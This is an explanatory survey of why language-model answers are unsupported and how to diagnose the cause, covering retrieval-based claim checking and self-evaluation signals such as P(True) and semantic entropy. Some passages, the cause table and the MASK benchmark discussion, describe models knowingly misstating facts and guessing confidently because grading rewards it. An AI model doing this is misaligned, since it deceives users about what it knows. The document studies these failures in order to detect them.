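# Classifying why language model answers are unsupported: knowledge gaps versus other failure types

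## What an unsupported answer is, and which causes have to be told apart

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical weights that its developers set by training it on a very large body of text. People use such models to answer questions, and some of the answers are fluent but wrong, or contain details that no source supports. These mistakes look alike but have different causes. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned the fact but failed to produce it. It may also have learned a falsehood from its training text, or misread a document that the user pasted in. To fix a mistake, you need to know its cause, because looking up the fact helps in only some of these cases.

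### Unsupported, false and unverifiable

A *claim* is one statement in an answer that someone can check by itself. An answer is *unsupported* when the evidence consulted contradicts at least one of its claims or fails to back it. The claim may still be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reference text doesn't mention the date, so the addition is unsupported, though it may well be accurate.

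A *false* claim conflicts with the facts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse actually won. An *unverifiable* claim is one that the available evidence can neither confirm nor refute. The paper's example is a model saying that Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, has a population of two million. That claim is neither true nor false until some document about the country states a figure. A fourth case is the false claim that passes as supported because its source is wrong or out of date.

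How much a missing source matters depends on the task. If a user wants an answer drawn only from a given contract, a claim with no basis in the contract is a failure, even if it is true. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that failing to find a source in an open search does not make a claim false. A check against sources therefore needs at least three verdicts: supported, contradicted and not found.

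The evaluator must also decide in advance what counts as evidence. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is factually correct. It might count as an error in research on summarization but not in research on open question answering.

### What the model has stored, and what "hallucination" means

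*Parametric knowledge* is information stored in a model's weights, as opposed to text supplied with the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that an outsider cannot verify whether a model possesses a fact, so it uses a behavioural test instead. It counts knowledge as accessible if some equivalent wording of the question brings out the right answer with no change to the weights. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes what one model lacks from what no human knows, which matters in practice because a search can fill only the first kind of gap.

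The usual word for all these mistakes is *hallucination*, and researchers do not agree on what it covers. It came in through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" as the standard definition. Once models began to answer questions with no source attached, the definitions drifted apart:

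- Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mean plausible falsehoods.
- Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, mean output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the user's input. On this definition, a model whose training text stops in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is wrong about the world and has not hallucinated.
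- Kim and colleagues mean a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt. A model that replies "I am not sure, but maybe 1912" has not hallucinated either, even if 1912 is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so. Published "hallucination rates" are therefore hard to compare. Calling an answer "unsupported" is a narrower claim, because it concerns only the evidence consulted.

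### Sorting by appearance and sorting by cause

The older way to classify these errors is by what is wrong with the text. An *intrinsic* error contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* error adds something that nobody can verify from it. A later version separates factuality (whether the text agrees with the world) from faithfulness (whether it agrees with the input and with itself). The advantage of such schemes is that an annotator needs only the answer and the reference to apply them, and they are still used. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, labels each faulty stretch of text separately because one response can contain several errors. Of these stretches, 58.9% are labelled as factual contradiction, 27.4% as context inconsistency and 11.1% as fabrication. The rest are irrelevant responses and faulty logic.

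Those shares describe the output well but do little to help a developer choose a fix. A wrong date is a factual contradiction whether the model never stored the correct date, stored it but failed to recall it, or learned the wrong date from an inaccurate web page.

Some schemes still try to infer the cause from the text. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained a detector on eleven error types, including "factual recall error" and "factual inference error". The larger version of the detector picked the right fine-grained label 83% of the time overall, but its F1 scores on these two types were only 35.9 and 26.9 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its finds that are right.) The detector often classified these errors as correct text, and it confused the two types with each other. A deeper problem is that Xu and colleagues made their training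 examples by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, distort correct answers on request, so the examples labelled "recall error" did not come from a model failing to recall something.

Sorting wrong answers by cause starts with whether the model has the relevant fact. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) drew this distinction, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, tested whether the two kinds of error respond differently to the same fix. It used activation steering, which alters a model's internal numbers while it generates text and can only work with information already there. Steering cut errors by as much as 22% where the paper's test had found the knowledge present, and by less than 8% where it had not. This is the direction one would expect if the two kinds of error differ, though the three models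 were small (7 to 9 billion weights) and the figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

Researchers do not always check why an answer is unsupported before they choose a remedy. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% of the papers concluded that the model needed outside knowledge, and 11% reached that conclusion without testing whether another wording, instruction or sampling setting would have removed the error. Skipping these tests could waste a lot of effort, because the strongest models appear to store most of the facts tested in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) but still often fail to recall them.

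Researchers can also look for the cause in a model's training text. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) traced wrong claims back to this text and checked whether it contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither. The results varied by subject. When models were wrong about where US senators went to college, the correct information was often in the training text. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that these errors have no single cause.

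### The causes and their remedies

The table lists eight causes. The examples for the slip and the knowing misstatement are invented; the others come from the works named.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing knowledge**: the model has not stored the fact | Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates | Retrieval; abstention where no source exists; retraining on more data |
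| **Inaccessible knowledge**: the fact is in the weights, but the model does not recall it for this question | A model can state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, Calderon and colleagues note, yet fail to answer which band played its first gig there | Asking again in other words; letting the model reason before it answers |
| **Learned falsehood**: the model has stored a wrong answer and repeats it | Models import software packages that do not exist, and Ravichander and colleagues often found the same names in training text | Correction from a trusted source; retraining on corrected data |
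| **Slip**: a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right | A model names Canberra as Australia's capital nine times and Sydney once | Asking again several times and keeping the commonest answer |
| **Reasoning failure**: the model draws a wrong conclusion from what it has | For 5 + 5 × 5 a model gives 50, in an example from Alansari and Luqman | Correcting the faulty step; a calculator or similar tool |
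| **Failure to use supplied evidence**: the right information is in the prompt, and the answer ignores or distorts it | An article reports that a company's revenue missed expectations, and the summary, in an example from Liu and colleagues, has it exceeding them | Checking the answer against the passage and asking again |
| **Knowing misstatement**: the model presents as fact something its own reasoning treats as unknown or false | The model's reasoning records that it found no such court ruling, and its answer cites one | Abstention; retraining that rewards honest reports |
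| **Checker error**: the check flags a correct claim or passes a false one | Bang and colleagues found 2.8% of their automatically written reference answers wrong in a sample | Repairing the check; no change to the model |

Missing knowledge would do little harm if models said "I don't know", but they often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues trace this guessing to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than the zero for abstaining. They also derive a lower limit on the error rate of models that have completed only the first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

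There is no sharp boundary between inaccessible knowledge and a slip. Most systems choose each token partly at random, so a single failure can come from the wording of the question or from an unlucky draw. Kim and colleagues call both *semantic illusions*, their term for any confident error that some equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting corrects. If nothing they try corrects the error and the model's answers never express doubt, they call it a *confabulation*. That label covers missing knowledge, learned falsehoods, and stored facts that none of the variants retrieved.

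Outdated facts fit two rows of the table, because the old value is in the weights and the new one is missing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests them separately from plain factual gaps. For learned falsehoods in general, telling the model to abstain when unsure may not help much. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared wrong answers that a model holds with strong internal belief to ordinary wrong answers, using prompts that demanded different degrees of honesty. Under every prompt, the model refused to answer less often when it held the wrong answer strongly.

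Reasoning failures and failures to use evidence both occur when the model has all the information it needs in its context, so adding more documents would not address either. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that examines reasoning step by step, includes a clear example of each. In *reversed reasoning*, the model treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one, or swaps cause and effect. In *evidence neglect*, it claims that information is missing from a passage that contains it.

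Knowing misstatement is the hardest cause to identify with confidence. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the receiver take it as true, and it measures a model's "belief" by the consistency of its responses. Yu and colleagues require more evidence of intent than a false, persistent or self-contradictory answer. An investigator would have to vary the model's incentives or test what information it had access to.

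Checker error belongs on the list because it looks the same as a model error in the data. Ravichander and colleagues compared their automatic verifiers with human judgement on 100 claims for each of three tasks and found agreement of 91%, 92% and 83%. At 83% agreement, roughly one verdict in six is open to dispute.

### Why one wrong answer seldom reveals its cause

If a model answers the Boardwalk question with "The Stone Roses", nearly every cause in the table could explain the answer. The training text may have lacked the fact, stated it only in the other direction, or included a fan page that named the wrong band. Sampling may have picked an unlikely token. The model may have reasoned from "Manchester club" to "Manchester band", or overlooked a document in the prompt that names Oasis. It may have called the answer a guess in its hidden reasoning but left that warning out of its reply.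 If the reference answer were wrong, even a correct reply would be marked wrong.

Grading the answer right or wrong does not narrow this down. It does not even separate a confident mistake from a hedged one. Nor does precision in the answer help: a user who asked for Kalai's birthday once would have seen a single exact date, and only the second and third attempts gave the guessing away. Diagnosis has to add evidence from outside the answer, in this order:

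1. Split the answer into claims and run a *retrieval check* on each: search outside sources and judge the claim supported, contradicted or not found.
2. Collect a *self-evaluation*, meaning any signal of how far the model stands by its answer, such as a stated confidence or the agreement among repeated answers.
3. Read the two results together. A contradicted claim that the model stands by has different likely causes from one that it already doubts.
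4. Apply the *re-asking test*: put the question in equivalent forms and see whether any of them brings out the right answer.
5. Where the weights or the training text are open to inspection, look for the fact there.
6. Test for faulty reasoning, misread evidence and dishonest reporting, which can occur whether or not the model has stored the fact.
7. Try the resulting labels on cases with a known cause, and count how often they are wrong.

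## Check each claim against retrieved evidence

### From an answer to a verdict

A program runs nearly all of a retrieval check, usually with another language model judging the claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why the check takes several steps. A model writes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions in passing that Taylor Hackford directed the film *The Devil's Advocate*.

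The program first splits the text into claims, because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed the two kinds. Splitting can also give different results on the same text. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses twice with an automatic checker called VeriScore, and fewer than half of the responses produced the same list of claims both times. If the splitter drops a claim, the judge can't check it.

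Each claim then has to make sense on its own. The splitter may produce a claim that Taylor Hackford directed "the film", which can't be checked without knowing which film it means, so the program replaces "the film" with the title. Evidence also benefits from this kind of rewriting. In *From Articles to Premises* (2026), sentences from fact-checking articles were easier to retrieve after a model had rewritten them to stand alone.

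Next, the program turns the claim into one or more search queries and collects passages. The pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) is typical. It picks the five Wikipedia pages most relevant to a claim and takes the five best pieces of evidence from them. For one of its two test sets, it searches Google instead.

Finally, the judge compares the claim with the passages, and it should rely on nothing else. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, instruct their judge to "use ONLY the passages provided". Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani, in *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, instead tell the judge to use its own knowledge when the search returns nothing useful. That may be reasonable for spotting errors, but it makes the check unsuitable for diagnosis,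 because the result is then only a second model's opinion, or a self-evaluation if the same model wrote the answer. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 rated 81% of its own answers to one question set correct without search and 64% with it, which was much closer to the 63% score from a comparison with reference answers.

### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore established the method. Min and colleagues define the score of one response *y*, given a knowledge source *C*, as

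*f(y)* = (claims in *y* that *C* supports) ÷ (all claims in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts it answers. If a response contains 35 claims and Wikipedia supports 21 of them, *f(y)* is 0.6. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. The average excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people.

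Human raters applied this to biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5%. Min and colleagues assigned two raters to a tenth of the data, and the raters agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the labels for the three systems, respectively.

They also automated the procedure, with a reported error rate below 2%. This is the gap between the program's average score and the raters' average, so wrongly rejected claims can cancel out wrongly accepted ones. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller open model did, but its averages were often further off because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. A diagnosis concerns individual claims, so it needs the error rate per claim.

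SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024. It replaces Wikipedia with Google Search, rewrites each claim to stand alone, drops claims it classifies as irrelevant, and runs five searches per claim by default. Zhao and colleagues compared both methods with three human annotators who could use the whole internet. On 786 claims from biographies, FActScore matched the annotators' majority verdict 70% of the time and SAFE did so 84% of the time. Much of the difference comes from claims like the Hackford one, where Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention who directed the film but the film's own page does.

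Zhao and colleagues' checker, BAFE, reached 89%. It tries Wikipedia first, then runs a single Google search for whatever is still unsupported. Checking a response took about 7 minutes and cost about 7 cents, compared with 29 minutes and 49 cents for SAFE. The researchers suspect that SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates and snippets without enough context. They tested their own method on one kind of text, so the ranking is less certain than the general point that the choice of source matters a great deal.

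### Why three verdicts are better than two

FActScore marks each relevant claim as supported or not supported. That is enough to compute a score, but "not supported" covers very different situations. Min and colleagues looked at 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" claims. In 13, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For instance, the model named a baseball player Pitcher of the Year when he was Pitcher of the Week. In 7, the relevant pages didn't mention something they should have mentioned if it were true. Another 5 were subjective statements, and 3 were mistakes by the raters. One claim was irrelevant, and in the last case Wikipedia was wrong.

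When the retrieved evidence contradicts a claim, it also gives the correct answer, so an investigator can later reword the question and see whether the model produces that answer. When the search finds evidence neither for nor against the claim, it makes sense to search again before concluding anything about the model.

In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rebuild scientific papers from summaries, then compared each claim in the rebuilt papers with the original and gave it one of three verdicts. A claim counts as neutral if the original neither supports nor contradicts it. A second program re-examines every contradiction before it counts as an error.

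*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) merges "refuted" and "not enough information" into one verdict on the ground that the line between them is highly subjective. *LLMpedia* (2026) offers some support for this. Its human reviewers agreed with 94% of the judge's "insufficient" verdicts and 88% of its "supported" ones, but only 82% of its "refuted" ones. The usual dispute was whether the evidence contradicted the claim or just failed to mention it. With 33 claims per verdict, the differences in agreement could be due to chance. Even if they are real, reviewers disagreed with about one "refuted" verdict in five, which seems a better reason to check those verdicts again than to merge the two categories.

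### How accurate current checkers are

Judges make many mistakes even when they have the right document. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report results on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 claims with their source texts and human labels. They use *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of supported claims that a judge passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. In November 2026 the best published average across the collection's eleven datasets was about 79.5%, and Hobbs and Hinson, who work for the company that makes GauntletScore, report the same level for it. The leading systems score around 90% on one dataset but around 60% on ExpertQA, which consists of questions from specialists.

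Two of the models that Hobbs and Hinson tested individually passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. The share of such a checker's flags that are correct depends on how many claims are unsupported. If 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, it would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the 900 supported claims, so only about 40% of its flags would be correct. If 500 were unsupported, about 86% would be correct. As models make fewer unsupported claims, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms unless the checkers improve too.

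Audits of complete checkers, which also have to find the evidence, give varied results. In the VeriScore study, two authors labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on just 78% of the claims, so part of the problem lies in the task. On those claims, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The checker for legal answers in *GANDR* (2026) did better. Measured against the judgments of two law-trained annotators on 148 claims, it was right in 80% of its flags and caught 88% of the claims that the annotators questioned. The 88% is an upper limit, because the annotators saw only the claims that the splitter had produced.

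The best result comes from a narrow task. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check the official answers in cybersecurity tests, with searches restricted to authoritative security sources. Human reviewers confirmed 46 of 50 decisions, found two wrong, and could not settle the other two from the cited evidence. Restricting the sources and allowing the model to answer "uncertain" may both have helped, but the sample is too small to determine how much.

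Two checkers can also disagree about the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarizes Reddit discussions. MiniCheck, a small model built for this kind of checking, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a general language model flagged 11.0%. Only 8.7% were flagged by both. But both checkers ranked finance as the least reliable topic, which suggests that such figures are safer for comparing topics than for stating how often a system is wrong.

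### Where the check goes wrong

The most common weakness of this check is probably the source of the evidence. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A "not found" verdict from a single source is therefore weak evidence against a claim.

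Sources also go out of date. If a guideline changes and the checker still uses the old edition, it will flag a correct answer and pass an obsolete one. Recording the date of the evidence next to each verdict may help readers tell whether the model or the source is out of date.

Retrieval can also miss contradicting evidence when the program builds its query from a false claim. *KnowHalu* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an answer that credits the score of *Star Wars* to Joy Williams. The query "Did Joy Williams compose the score for 'Star Wars'?" repeats the error, so the search tends to return pages about Joy Williams, which may not mention the film. The query "Who composed the score for 'Star Wars'?" leads to John Williams, which contradicts the answer.

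Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of query on 1,000 questions, each paired with one right and one wrong answer. With queries built from the answer, one version of their system correctly labelled 57% of the wrong answers and 64% of the right ones. With open queries, it correctly labelled about 66% of the wrong answers and 59% of the right ones. Using both kinds together raised these figures to 68% and 66%, and the share of wrong answers left inconclusive fell from 20% to 9%. The judge was a small model that is now old, and ChatGPT was prompted to write the wrong answers, so the exact percentages mean little today. The underlying problem should persist with better judges, because a judge can't find a contradiction in passages the search didn't return.

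Shared names can also cause errors. A search for "John Williams" brings up both the film composer and a classical guitarist, and a judge that confuses them can refute a true claim or confirm a false one. Adding a profession or a date to the claim before searching reduces the risk, provided the added detail is correct.

The judge can also misread a good passage. In *AtomCite* (2026), which checks citations to pages of long documents, a judge given only the plain text extracted from a page missed almost no errors, but it also wrongly flagged nearly half of the claims that the page supported. A version that used the page image still caught 97% to 99% of the errors and had the lowest false-alarm rate of the methods compared. Claims that something does not exist or never happened are also hard to check because there may be no passage to cite, and *GANDR* lists them as unsolved.

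### An audit of 606 refuted claims

Masimov and colleagues provide the most detailed count of these mistakes. They wrote 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines and had GPT-5.4 answer them from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split the answers into claims and judged each one against passages from 627 records that the team had checked by hand against the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, in up to three rounds. The team ran every question three times under each of four retrieval settings, for a total of 1,920 runs, and then examined all 606 refutations from the first round of checking. These refutations covered 160 distinct claims.

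| Finding of the audit | Refutations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source backs the claim, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The checker reported about twice as many errors as there were. The classification of the last row is debatable. Masimov and colleagues do not count these claims as hallucinations, but a clinician who needs the current recommendation would still want to know about them. As a failure type, they look like outdated knowledge.

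A stronger judge would probably have helped only in part. Given the same claims and passages, GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 real contradictions, but it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had cleared. Either the two models share a weakness or some of the audit's labels are wrong. Labeling errors are hard to rule out because a single internist, who is also an author of the paper, did all the clinical review.

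The program also introduced errors when it acted on false refutations. Of 75 distinct correct claims that the checker had refuted, 15 became wrong when the program rewrote them. The audit found 49 genuine errors among the refuted claims still present in the final answers, and 17 of these came from the correction step. A retrieval check therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate when it feeds an automatic rewrite than when it sends its flags to a human reader.

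To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. Five were wrong, all by small margins. For example, one gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, but the guideline has 170. Masimov and colleagues weighted the results to account for how they had drawn the sample and estimated a miss rate of 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

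Across 14,274 accepted claims, this estimate implies about 450 missed errors, compared with the 284 that the checker caught. The interval runs from 95 to 963, so it is unclear whether the checker missed more errors than it caught. The paper's most favourable result, that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, excludes these missed errors because it counts only claims that the checker was still refuting at the end.

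Repeating the check cost little and caught more errors. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors the audit had confirmed, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Claims refuted under all four retrieval settings were also more likely to be real errors (56%) than those refuted under only one (26%).

### What a verdict says about the model

Even a perfect retrieval check would show only whether a claim is true, not what the model had stored. If a model answers the Boardwalk question with the Stone Roses, the check returns "contradicted" whatever caused the error. Finding out what the training text contained requires a separate search of that text.

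A "supported" verdict doesn't show why the model produced a claim either. A lucky guess at a birthday passes the check, as does a date the model learned well. If the model had a search engine while it wrote, a supported claim may have come from a web page rather than its weights. The check can even confirm a falsehood the model learned, if the search returns the inaccurate page it learned from or a copy of that page.

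## Ask the model to evaluate its own answer

Self-evaluation signals give some evidence about what the model has stored, and most are easy to collect. But they measure different things, and a model's evaluation can strongly support its own wrong answer.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model has named the Stone Roses as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. An investigator could ask:

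- Would the model give this answer again? Repeating the question shows this.
- Does the model judge the answer true? The investigator shows the model its own answer and asks for a verdict.
- Does the model say that it is unsure? The answer may already contain a hedge, or the investigator can ask for a confidence.

The doubt a model expresses often doesn't match how much its answers vary. The model asked for Adam Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, each of them exact. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) measures expressed doubt and variation among sampled answers separately, and attributes overconfident errors to a mismatch between them.

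Mixing up these questions can also make a detector look better than it is, because it can score well largely by flagging answers that already express doubt. When Kim and colleagues compared detection methods, those based on verbal signals were best at finding such answers and worst at finding confabulations, which contain no hedges. In one setting, uncertainty-based methods in general missed half of the confabulations.

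### P(True): show the model its answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a direct way to ask whether a model judges its answer true:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, presents the answer as a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. A program reads the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". This number is P(True).

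Their largest model had 52 billion weights. The answers it gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Results on short-answer tasks improved when the prompt listed five sampled answers before asking about one of them. For example, a prompt asking whether the third US president was "James Monroe" would also show that the model had answered "Thomas Jefferson" twice. Listing samples helped less with long answers, such as computer programs.

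To use P(True) as a probability, an investigator needs to know whether it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers rated 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. AUROC can't show this, because it depends only on the ranking. A model that rates every right answer 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its probabilities are useless. The *Brier score* reflects both ranking and calibration:

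*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *cᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of answers, *pᵢ* is P(True) for answer *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer rated 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, while a right answer with the same rating adds 0.01. Lower scores are better, and rating every answer 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, a model trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant also looked badly calibrated, though flattening its probabilities by a fixed amount mostly corrected this. These results are for 2022 models, so they don't show how well a 2026 model is calibrated. An investigator has to measure that on questions with known answers, using the same prompt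 as the diagnosis.

### P(IK): predict whether the model knows

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a question, before seeing any proposed answer. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, the model produced 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the model learned to predict about 0.67.

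After training on trivia questions, the largest model predicted its own success on new trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.86. On a task where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.85 once training included that task. P(IK) may therefore be unreliable on subjects outside its training data.

P(IK) might also measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, the researchers compared two models trained on different text. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only it got right and 0.41 on questions that only the second got right. The second model's average was 0.48 on questions that only it got right and 0.41 on questions that only the first got right. The predictions therefore contain a little information about the particular model.

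Even a perfect P(IK) would measure only how likely the model is to answer correctly, and a model can answer correctly without knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, in which a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random.

### Stated confidence and token probability

The simplest signal is a *stated confidence*, such as "I am 80% sure", which requires only an ordinary chat window. But the number is generated text, so training that changes how a model expresses uncertainty can change the number without changing the knowledge stored in the model.

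*Token probability* requires access to the probability the model gave each token, but no further question. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "The", "Stone" and "Roses" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.98, the answer has a probability of about 0.44. Longer answers get lower values, so programs often average the logarithms of the token probabilities.

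A low value may only mean that the model could have phrased the answer differently. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability, although both correctly answer who the first US president was. When the original model's probabilities are unavailable, a program can run the text through a second model, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result describes the second model's uncertainty.

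### Consistency and semantic entropy

Consistency checks compare several answers to the same question. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, uses them to detect hallucinations. According to *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), its premise is that repeated samples should agree if the model knows the fact, so an answer is probably hallucinated if they disagree. A basic score is the share of new answers that disagree with the original, so if 3 out of 10 disagree, the score is 0.3.

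*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The original method adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. The version in *HalluScan* (2026) needs only the text, because it counts answers. If *K* answers fall into *M* groups and group *k* contains *nₖ* of them, then

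*pₖ* = *nₖ* / *K*  and  *H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*, summed over the *M* groups.

Suppose the model answers the Boardwalk question five times: "The Stone Roses", "It was the Stone Roses", "The Stone Roses did", "Oasis" and "Happy Mondays". There are three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95.

Five identical answers would give 0, and five answers with different meanings would give the maximum, ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Dividing this example's score by the maximum gives a normalised score of 0.59. A program that compared exact wording would count five different answers and report the maximum, even though three of them name the same band.

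The score depends a lot on the grouping. If the third answer had been "The Stone Roses, in 1991", it would imply the first, but not the reverse. A strict program would create a fourth group, and *H* would rise to 1.33 although the model had named the same bands. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives a similar example, in which two accurate descriptions of heating ice fail the two-way test because they present the information in a different order. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), automatic methods agreed with a human rater on roughly 80% to 90% of the pairs of answers.

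Five samples can also miss an alternative. If the model answers "Oasis" 10% of the time, the chance that Oasis never appears in five answers is 0.9⁵, or 59%. More samples reduce this risk but take more compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical estimate of the entropy that lets the method run with much less compute.

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Extra cost |
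|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Whether the model judges the answer true | Probabilities of "true" and "false" | One short call |
| P(IK) | Whether the model is likely to answer correctly | Weights, for training | Many sampled answers during training, very little afterwards |
| Stated confidence | Whether the model says it is unsure | Text only | One short call, or none if the answer includes it |
| Token probability | How likely this exact wording was | Token probabilities | None |
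| Agreement among answers | Whether the model would repeat the answer | Text only | Often ten more answers, plus comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | How widely the answers spread over different meanings | Text only, or token probabilities for the original version | Several more answers, plus up to 20 one-way comparisons for five answers |

These signals don't all detect the same errors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect only what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Kim and colleagues use the word differently, and include a falsehood that the model repeats every time. Semantic entropy is suited to arbitrary errors and would miss the repeated falsehood. Signals read from a model's internal activations may do better on confabulations in Kim and colleagues'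 sense, but they require access to those activations.

### How well models recognise their own errors

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models almost always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime, then added that 13 × 745 = 9677.

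The researchers then took the false claims out of the explanations and asked the same model about each one in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. For instance, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern *snowballing*, in which the model gives a wrong answer and then produces further errors that fit it. These errors are slips caused by the model's earlier words rather than by missing knowledge.

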